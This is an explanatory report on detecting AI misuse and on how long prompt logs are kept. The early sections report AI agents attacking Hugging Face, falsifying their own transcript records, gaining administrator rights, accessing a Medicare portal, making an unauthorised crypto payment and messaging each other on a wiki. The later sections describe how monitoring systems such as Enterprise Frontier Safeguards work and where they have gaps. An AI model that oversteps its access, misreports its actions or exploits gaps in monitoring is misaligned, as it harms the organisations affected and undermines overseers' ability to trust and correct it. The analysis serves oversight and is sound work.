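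METR then tested whether the larger collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but that the transcripts held only a little over 90% of that activity. Some transcripts had ended early or lost entries when an agent's working environment restarted. With a sample of 100, a result of 90% has a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%, so the missing share could be as high as about 17%.

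Some of the surviving entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

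Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At an average of 5 million, 1,300 of them would take one person more than 160 years of full-time reading. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the attackers' reasoning often swayed it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that a change submitted with stolen credentials was malicious. METR spot-checked the results but expects it missed some errors.

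These problems probably don't undermine the main findings. METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack, and a few misread transcripts wouldn't change that number much. Its explanations of why individual agents acted as they did are less reliable, because they depend on which passages an AI reader chose and how it summarized them.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator's rights over the system that stored the board, so they could have altered messages before they were copied. METR thinks it unlikely that they did. If OpenAI had kept the board's log in a separate archive that the agents couldn't reach, METR wouldn't have had to make that judgement.

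OpenAI also set limits on the review. METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation had worked. The review didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its wording decisions.

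METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this review, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR couldn't rerun the main model on the same task under different conditions to see what made it attack.

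### Weeks between an event and its discovery

*Detection delay* is the time between an event and its discovery. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

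A case in Australia took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, also as part of an internal test, when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by Services Australia. The agent read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament that make it possible to break the delay into stages.

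| Stage | Dates in Australian Eastern time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to its first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

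The access and the email were 83 days apart. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84, apparently because it combines the American date of the access, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. Putting both dates in UTC would have avoided this error.

Better detection would have shortened only the first stage. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable because a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia could test its own server, and it confirmed the vulnerability four days after reading the email. An early, uncertain warning would probably have served the agency better, because anyone else who found the weakness could also have used it until the agency knew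 about it. OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

Services Australia's own monitoring hadn't caught the access either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. The discovery therefore depended on OpenAI keeping its transcripts and later reviewing them, in a search that covered billions of test and training runs. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, this one would have been gone more than three weeks before OpenAI found it.

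Searching 50 petabytes of old records costs $500,000 a day, according to *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). This figure comes from a small news site, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

Such delays were common at OpenAI in 2026. By mid-October, its public list of incidents in which models had acted without authorisation had 19 entries. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had taken place in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. The list can't be used to calculate a typical delay because it omits incidents that nobody has found yet, which may have the longest delays.

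These cases involved tests and research, and OpenAI didn't monitor all of that traffic at the time. Forlini quotes the company as saying it has since extended monitoring to all its evaluations and reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). A provider that already runs classifiers on its customers' traffic may find misuse there sooner. The cases are better evidence of what happens when a company keeps records but no person or program checks them promptly.

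Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice an incident. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers on AI agents that had been using a German wiki to exchange messages. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the wiki's moderators were already deleting the pages in June. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the timing of the visits is indirect evidence, and OpenAI could settle the question by checking its own logs.

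Weeks of delay are especially harmful because attacks with AI can be over in hours. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal group that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviewed its logs once a day would probably have found that attack too late to prevent it but soon enough to warn the company's customers, who would have remained exposed if the team had taken 54 days.

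An incident can continue long after monitoring detects it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it wasn't supposed to reach. The monitoring system raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the contact, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI then reviewed its procedures for stopping runs. It also found similar cases whose seriousness its monitoring had underrated, sometimes because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for and so appeared never to have reached the outside service.

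## How long to keep prompt logs and who may read them

A longer *retention period* (the time a company keeps a record before deleting it) makes old incidents such as the Medicare access easier to investigate, but it also leaves more private text that someone could steal or misuse.

Old prompt logs can reveal misuse spread over many requests, and a company can run a better classifier over them. If a user appeals a ban six weeks later, a reviewer can check the decision properly only if the conversation still exists.

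The risks grow with the amount of text stored. At 9,000 exchanges a day, the furniture retailer would hold 270,000 exchanges if it kept them for 30 days and about 3.3 million if it kept them for a year. A thief who got into the log could copy them all. An employee could look up a neighbour's conversations, and a court could order the retailer to hand over text that has nothing to do with misuse. The marketing team might also want to search the log for sales leads, although customers wrote to the assistant about their deliveries.

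### A slow abuser and a 30-day window

Suppose a provider has a rule that alerts staff when one account makes eight related requests, such as questions about successive steps in making a poison. If an abuser sends one every five days and the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, the log holds only about six of these requests at any time. The rule never triggers, even if the abuser sends 73 requests over a year. If the provider keeps prompts for 60 days, the rule triggers on the eighth request, 35 days after the first.

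To keep eight evenly spaced requests in the log at once, the retention period has to be at least seven times the gap between them. A 30-day period is long enough if the abuser sends a request every four days, and a 60-day period is long enough for one every eight days. An abuser who knows the period can slow down so that the log never holds all eight, but at one request every nine days, a task that needs 100 requests would take nearly two and a half years. Doubling the period also doubles the amount of other users' text in storage.

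The provider could instead delete the text after 30 days but keep each request's classifier score for a year, with the account, the date and the type of misuse. The rule can then count high scores and still trigger on day 35. By then the first request's text has been deleted and the second's is due for deletion, so reviewers can read six or seven of the eight requests. If the abuser sends a request only every 20 days, the eighth arrives on day 140 and reviewers can read just the last two.

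For the other six, reviewers have only the scores, which they can't check. Eight high scores could come from a poisoner or from a nurse who often asks about overdoses. The rule also fails if the classifier gave the requests low scores at the time, which is likely if each one looked harmless by itself. Once the text is deleted, reviewers can't rescore it with a better classifier.

Classifier scores reveal less than conversations, but they are still sensitive. A record that someone's account scored 0.94 for self-harm on 3 March could embarrass that person or lead to them losing a job, even if the score was wrong.

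### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

The table below gives Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms for consumers, for businesses that call a model through an API (the interface for software), and for businesses with *zero data retention* (ZDR). Under ZDR, the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing a request, with some exceptions. The terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *API and data retention*, and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI may have changed its terms since then.

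| Provider and use | Usual period for text | Main exceptions | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text, 7 years for the scores of flagged chats, and 5 years for de-identified text if the user allows training | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, business API | None by default, but 30 days for its most capable models | Up to 2 years for flagged text, and various periods for features that need storage | November 2026 |
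| Anthropic, ZDR | None after the response | Up to 2 years for flagged text, and longer if the law requires it | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, consumer | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons | June 2025 |
| OpenAI, business API | 30 days | Legal requirements, and features that store conversations | June 2025 |
| OpenAI, ZDR | None | None stated | June 2025 |

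Anthropic's terms for ordinary API use are not entirely clear. Anthropic says it doesn't keep conversation content by default, but it calls the setting that turns on retention "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A business that has promised its own customers a particular retention period should check its contract with Anthropic.

Anthropic can keep a flagged consumer chat's score for seven years, about five years longer than the text. If the flag was wrong, nobody can use the conversation to prove it once the text is deleted. The seven-year period applies only to flagged chats, so it wouldn't help catch someone who spreads abuse over many requests that each score just below the threshold.

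### What zero data retention leaves out

Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement covers ordinary API calls, and Claude Code when developers use it with a business's API keys. It doesn't cover consumer plans, the chat products for teams and large companies, or the Claude Console, the website where developers manage their accounts. If one of the retailer's engineers pasted a customer's conversation into the Console to test a new prompt, the arrangement wouldn't cover that text.

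Zero data retention (ZDR) also doesn't cover some API features. According to Anthropic, batch processing, which handles many requests together, stores data for 29 days. Running code on Anthropic's servers can leave data there for up to 30 days, and uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they expire. The API doesn't block these features for customers with ZDR, so a developer who moved an overnight job to batch processing could put thousands of prompts into storage without the legal department knowing. For customers who have enabled its controls for American health-privacy law, Anthropic rejects most requests that use features not approved for health data. A company with ZDR could similarly block the features that ZDR doesn't cover at its own gateway.

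The exception for flagged text matters more, because a customer can't avoid it by choosing different features. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a business with 9,000 exchanges a day would have four or five flagged each day. If Anthropic kept them all for two years, it would eventually hold about 3,300 exchanges from a customer with nominally zero retention, and most of them could be harmless.

An employee's manager may also be able to read the logs. Through Anthropic's Compliance API, employers can obtain transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in apps such as Claude Code. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the employer sets a different period or has zero data retention (ZDR) for those sessions.

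### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that it overrode those agreements. These businesses could turn on retention for a single workspace and keep ZDR for older models in other workspaces.

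Anthropic's main reason for the retention rule was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company later added that some misuse had involved credentials stolen from business customers. This is a strong argument for including trusted companies in the rule, because requests made with stolen credentials appear to come from the customer. Anthropic also denied that it wanted the text for training. These reasons don't explain why the period should be 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Thirty days is probably far more than staff need to spot hundreds of variations of one prompt, but it could be too short to catch an attacker who works slowly.

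Under the access rules Anthropic described, none of its staff can open a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A log that reviewers can't alter or suppress records every access. Eligible customers can use their own encryption keys and get records of access to their data.

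These are sensible controls, though customers have to take much of the description on trust. The words "for example" leave open what else might justify opening a conversation. The access log will deter a curious reviewer only if someone else checks it, so giving customers their own access records is probably the most valuable control. Anthropic's June policy gives the retention period as 30 days, but its *Covered Models* page gives "at least 30 days". A law firm that has to promise its clients a maximum would need to know which is right.

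Some customers objected immediately. On 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft was concerned that a rival company might see its data during an investigation if Anthropic's systems flagged it. On 9 June, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) had launched Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant with a notice that the model, unlike the other Claude models there, required retention.

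Anthropic published quotations supporting its approach from the heads of security at the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Anthropic chose the quotations, so they don't show what most customers thought. They may also reflect the speakers' jobs, since heads of security are responsible for catching misuse, whereas at Microsoft the legal and compliance teams were examining the terms.

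Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had particular difficulty with the retention requirement, according to Willing. Anthropic spoke with more than 100 business customers and concluded that they generally understood the security benefits, but that many found it hard to use a model that required retention. At the start of September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the text in storage the customer controls. It said eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. OpenAI had announced its own alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August.

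Thirty-day retention is still the default, so Willing's headline overstates the change. In November, Anthropic applied that default to the new Claude Fable 5.2. The temporary zero-data-retention option covers only eligible customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The retailer's public assistant probably wouldn't qualify, though a tool for its accountants might.

Offering this option weakened Anthropic's argument that it needed to keep everyone's text. It may have decided that established companies with internal tools posed less risk, or that it was losing too many sales. Its real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic.

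### The order to keep deleted chats

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was still deleting some conversations, often at users' request.

On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025). The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. A user who deleted a conversation about an illness in June would have expected it to be gone by July, but OpenAI had to keep it.

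The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without ZDR. OpenAI said it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with ZDR, for whom OpenAI had no text to preserve. The court confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on 27 May. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang also told OpenAI that the data wouldn't become public and that the order was "not forever".

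OpenAI called the order an overreach and challenged it, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people surely delete chats for other reasons, but if infringers were even slightly more likely to delete theirs, the remaining chats would underrepresent the copying. Preserving deleted chats to correct that bias burdened millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

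The two sides later negotiated an end to the order. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, explain that the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The agreement ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September, but continued preservation for certain accounts linked to listed internet domains. It also excluded conversations from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK.

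OpenAI still had to keep the remaining data it had set aside, which dated from April to September 2025. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could access this data, and only to meet legal obligations. The period begins before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April were still in OpenAI's systems in mid-May. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI's lawyers have told the court that the company keeps even text marked for deletion for 30 days.

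### Twenty million conversations

The later dispute concerned a different set of conversations. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew these at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business, university and API customers. People who had kept their old chats were therefore more likely to have them in this sample than people who had deleted theirs.

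OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had sufficiently weighed users' privacy against the value of the evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations.

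Removing the identifying details caused another dispute. When OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. At a hearing, Wang called the data "unusable" and said it involved about 15.4 million conversations, which works out to an average of more than 1,200 redactions each. OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January.

In July, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, had to replace over a million of the sample's 20 million conversations because the originals were gone, and hid its ability to search its logs. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*. In August it told the court that it hadn't violated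 the order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

OpenAI now uses the sample in its own defence. In October, it told the court that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. Even to double the total, the missing million conversations would need about 20 times the average rate of copying. But a count of word-for-word outputs leaves out close paraphrases, and the publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

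The case shows that a court can suspend a deletion schedule after users have relied on it. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build a way to pause deletion for particular users, regions or products before they need it. If the retailer could preserve only the conversations relevant to a lawsuit, it would have a much better chance of persuading a judge to let it delete the rest.

### European rules on keeping and deleting logs

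Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit prompt logs. Under *data minimisation*, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general maximum retention period. The retailer might justify keeping text for 30 days to detect people seeking other customers' addresses, but not for five years in case it became useful.

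The GDPR protects information about people, not business secrets as such, and it permits storage that is necessary and has a legal basis. Willing is therefore too broad in reporting that storing proprietary data under Anthropic's rule would violate the GDPR. But a hospital may be unable to show that its need for a particular model justifies letting another company hold patients' details for a month.

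The GDPR also lets people ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions for legal duties under EU or member-state law and for data needed in legal claims. An American court order doesn't clearly fit the first exception, and the second probably wouldn't cover millions of unrelated users. OpenAI therefore faced conflicting demands over European chats until the October agreement.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some companies to keep logs from *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow exceptions under other EU or national law,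 particularly data-protection law. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops the high-risk system, so if a software company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, the provider could be that company rather than Anthropic.

The retailer's assistant for sofa deliveries probably isn't high-risk, but a system that ranks its job applicants would be. Article 12 requires a record of events and doesn't expressly require the full text of every prompt, but keeping the text for six months is probably justified for the ranking system. If the retailer kept only the time, model version and ranking for that long and deleted the applicants' CVs sooner, nobody could check the ranking if a rejected applicant complained of discrimination in the fifth month.

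The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a company that wants to keep logs for six months needs a reason other than the AI Act's minimum, because the GDPR already applies.

### Which safeguards reduce which risks

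| Safeguard | Theft | Staff access | Court orders | Use for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short default period | Limits the loss to recent text | Limits browsing to recent text | Leaves less to hand over, unless a court stops deletion | Leaves less to use |
| Redaction before storage | Removes some names and secrets | Removes the same details | Removes the same details | Makes text about individuals less useful |
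| Encryption | Works well if the thief doesn't have the key | Works only against staff without the key | Does little if the company has the key | Does little if the company has the key |
| Access logs | May show what the thief read | Deter and expose snooping | No effect | May expose it |

A short default period is the best of these for most companies because it reduces every risk and doesn't rely on staff behaving well. But exceptions weaken it. If a company deletes ordinary text after 30 days but keeps flagged text for two years, a thief will find the most embarrassing conversations in the older part of the log.

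Redaction is most useful for details nobody will need, such as card numbers and passwords. It is a poor substitute for deletion, because a conversation can identify someone even if it doesn't include their name. A customer who mentions a rare illness, a village and a delivery date may be easy to find. More aggressive redaction removes more of these clues, but OpenAI's 19 billion redactions show that it can also make the text useless as evidence.

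Encryption protects a prompt log better against a stolen disk than against a stolen login, because the system decrypts the text for anyone who appears to have permission. Who holds the key matters more than how strong the encryption is. If the retailer keeps its own key and can withdraw it, it can stop a cloud host from reading the log later, but it can't recover anything the host has already copied. A court can still order the retailer to decrypt the text.

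Each entry in an access log should include a reason for the access. Suppose a reviewer at the retailer opens 40 conversations a day, then opens one more to see what a neighbour bought. The daily total would still look normal, but if the system requires a case number for each conversation, another employee can check whether the neighbour's conversation was part of a real case. The retailer could have the system list every access without a matching case, and could check a random sample of the rest each week.

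The company should also give staff different levels of access. Engineers who can work from metadata don't need routine permission to read customers' words. A few trained reviewers can open flagged conversations. Any other access should require a second person's approval and expire after a few hours. Such limits can delay urgent work, as they did when Anthropic's engineers were looking for the faults of August 2025, so the company should have someone available to approve emergency requests at night.

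The retailer could reasonably start by keeping ordinary text for 30 days. It could keep scores for six months to look for patterns that develop slowly, and keep the text of a flagged conversation until the case closes and the deadline for an appeal has passed. After a year, it should check how often staff used text more than two weeks old. If they almost never did, it could halve the 30-day period with little loss.

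## Detecting misuse when the provider holds no readable logs

A provider can link a request to an earlier one only if someone has kept the earlier text. After customers objected to Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced designs compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). In these designs, software compares a customer's requests over time, but the provider's staff can't read them.

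Anthropic announced its design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026 and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August and is also testing *private inference*, which would hide text from OpenAI even while its models process it.

Large banks helped shape Anthropic's design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the biggest US banks, spent months working on it with Anthropic. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look. The table compares the designs on similar questions.

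| Design | Location of stored text | Holder of the keys | What reads the stored text | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day retention, for direct customers | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | Automated systems, then a few approved reviewers | The text of flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer | Monitoring software, which AWS runs on Bedrock | An alert and metadata |
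| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer's infrastructure | Presumably the customer | OpenAI's automated systems | The type and severity of suspected misuse |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI | The customer | OpenAI's automated systems | The type and severity of suspected misuse |
| Private inference | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not the prompts or responses |

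### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Suppose the furniture retailer qualifies for EFS, and its accountants use an internal tool built on Claude Fable 5.2. The retailer supplies storage in its own cloud account, encrypts it with its own key and lets the monitoring software read it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud host bills the retailer for storing, reading and writing the data. For a company this size, staff time would probably cost far more than storage.

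When an accountant sends a question, Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it and can block it, as they do for other customers. Claude answers, and an encrypted record of the exchange goes to the retailer's storage, where it must stay for 30 days. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promises to delete its temporary copies promptly.

The monitoring software then reads the stored records together. Anthropic says it looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. Suppose a thief has the accounting tool's key. On Monday the thief asks how a remote-access program stores passwords, on Wednesday asks for a script that tests many logins, and on Friday asks how to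 delete log entries. An IT department might make any of these requests, but all three from an accounting tool in one week look like an attack.

It isn't clear how much traffic each scan covers. Metz, citing Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of frontier safeguards, reports "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Anthropic's announcement mentions only a "rolling window", and its data retention documentation gives no scan length. If each scan covered only 15 minutes of traffic, it would miss this thief, and there would be little reason to require 30 days of records. So each scan probably takes 15 minutes, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

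If the software flags any transcripts, it creates a *Safety Case* that lists the kind of harm, the status of the case and the transcript IDs, but contains no prompts or responses. The retailer's security team can collect it from storage or through an API. According to Abdullahi, the team then has seven calendar days to review the transcripts and respond. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata, but not the transcripts' text.

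The team may still have trouble reading the transcripts. According to Anthropic's documentation, as reported in Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the stored records are sealed, so even the customer's staff can't read them directly. The records can include the model's reasoning, which Anthropic may want to hide because rivals could train their own models on it. Abdullahi's account, however, implies that the customer has some way to read the flagged conversations. A cautious customer would still keep its own prompt log and check, before an incident, that it can use a transcript ID to retrieve the conversation.

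The seven-day deadline can also fall after the retention period ends. If the oldest request in a case is 26 days old when the case opens, storage that deletes records after 30 days will remove that request four days later, three days before the response is due. Seven days is far too slow for attacks like the three-hour cloud takeover in Anthropic's September threat report.

### Gaps in EFS coverage

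EFS has many of the same gaps as Anthropic's older ZDR arrangement, including for uploaded files and code that runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that, unlike under ZDR, the API refuses new batch jobs from EFS customers.

For the newest models, using a customer's own key also turns off *structured outputs*, which make Claude answer in a fixed format. In September, Anthropic said that none of the EFS controls would change the model's behaviour, prices or rate limits. That may be literally true, but an application that needs fixed-format answers could still stop working.

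A more serious uncertainty is whether the two-year exception for flagged text still applies under EFS. Anthropic's documentation doesn't make this clear. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text reaches the customer's storage. But the real-time classifiers check each exchange before then, so the older exception might still apply to anything they flag. A bank should settle this in its contract.

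On Bedrock, a customer has to trust AWS more than Anthropic, because AWS runs the monitoring software. In early November, AWS was giving full ZDR until 31 December 2026 to customers eligible for EFS. After that, its usual 30-day retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 would apply, with customer-owned storage as an option. If an eligible company hasn't set up its own storage by January, AWS may start storing its text again.

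### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system addresses the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions might reveal an attack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives a second example, an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop.

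OpenAI's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers assess each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing adds software that analyzes related interactions together. The text of these interactions can stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with a key the customer controls.

When the software detects a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems, appeal, and choose to send OpenAI some of the text. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that its staff can review them.

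OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared. The technical details weren't public when The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* covered the preview. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how its software reads text that stays on a customer's infrastructure. The software could run there and send out only the signal, or OpenAI could fetch the text for each scan, which would put it back on OpenAI's systems, if only briefly.

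### Private inference

With both EFS and Private Safety Processing, the model still has to process each prompt as readable text. Private inference is meant to hide that text from the provider even while the model processes it. Metz reports that OpenAI had reached an alpha test of private inference by late November, but doesn't describe the method.

One established method is *confidential computing*, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and prevents the machine's operator from reading it. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software requests a hash of the running program, which the processor signs with a key built into the chip. If the hash matches that of a program the customer trusts, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only that program can decrypt it, then sends it.

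This check, called *attestation*, identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that secretly copied every tenth prompt to OpenAI would also have a valid hash, so someone independent has to inspect the code. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. OpenAI would still need to detect misuse, and its classifiers could read the prompts only if they also ran inside the protected memory.

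### What a customer can verify

Customer-held keys protect stored text much better than text in use. Monitoring software must decrypt a conversation to scan it, because computing directly on encrypted text is far too slow for large language models. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but its software must be able to use them. An employee or intruder who could change that software might make it export the conversation instead of a category.

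With EFS, the retailer can confirm that records arrive in its storage, and its audit log can show when the monitoring software uses the retailer's key. If the accountants make 400 requests a week and the software suddenly decrypts 50,000 records, something is wrong. But the log can't show what the software did with the decrypted text. Anthropic's servers also had to read every prompt to answer it, and the retailer can't confirm that Anthropic deleted its temporary copies.

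OpenAI's limited signal is a useful safeguard if the software works as described. If there were 20 categories and five severity levels, for example, each signal could have only 100 values, far too few to reveal a conversation. A series of signals could still be sensitive, since repeated biology alerts from a law firm might suggest what kind of case it was working on. How much Anthropic learns is harder to judge, because its announcement doesn't specify the metadata.

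Help Net Security reports that under EFS, on the provider's side, only automated monitoring systems can access the text. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's mentions an outside audit of the monitoring software, so customers have to take such limits largely on trust. Neither announcement gives the share of attacks the software catches or the share of its alerts that are wrong.

### When the customer is the abuser or ignores alerts

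EFS works well when someone steals a customer's keys, because the customer is the victim and wants to know about the misuse, but it is much less useful when the customer is the abuser. If a small software company uses Claude to write ransomware, the Safety Case goes to that company, which can reply that it was testing its own systems. Anthropic knows that the software flagged a possible cyberattack, but Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check the company's explanation.

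An employee who handles the alerts could hide their own misuse in the same way. An intruder who controls the company's cloud account could delete Safety Cases or read them to learn which activities the software had detected. The company should therefore send a copy of each case to a separate system, as it would with its change logs.

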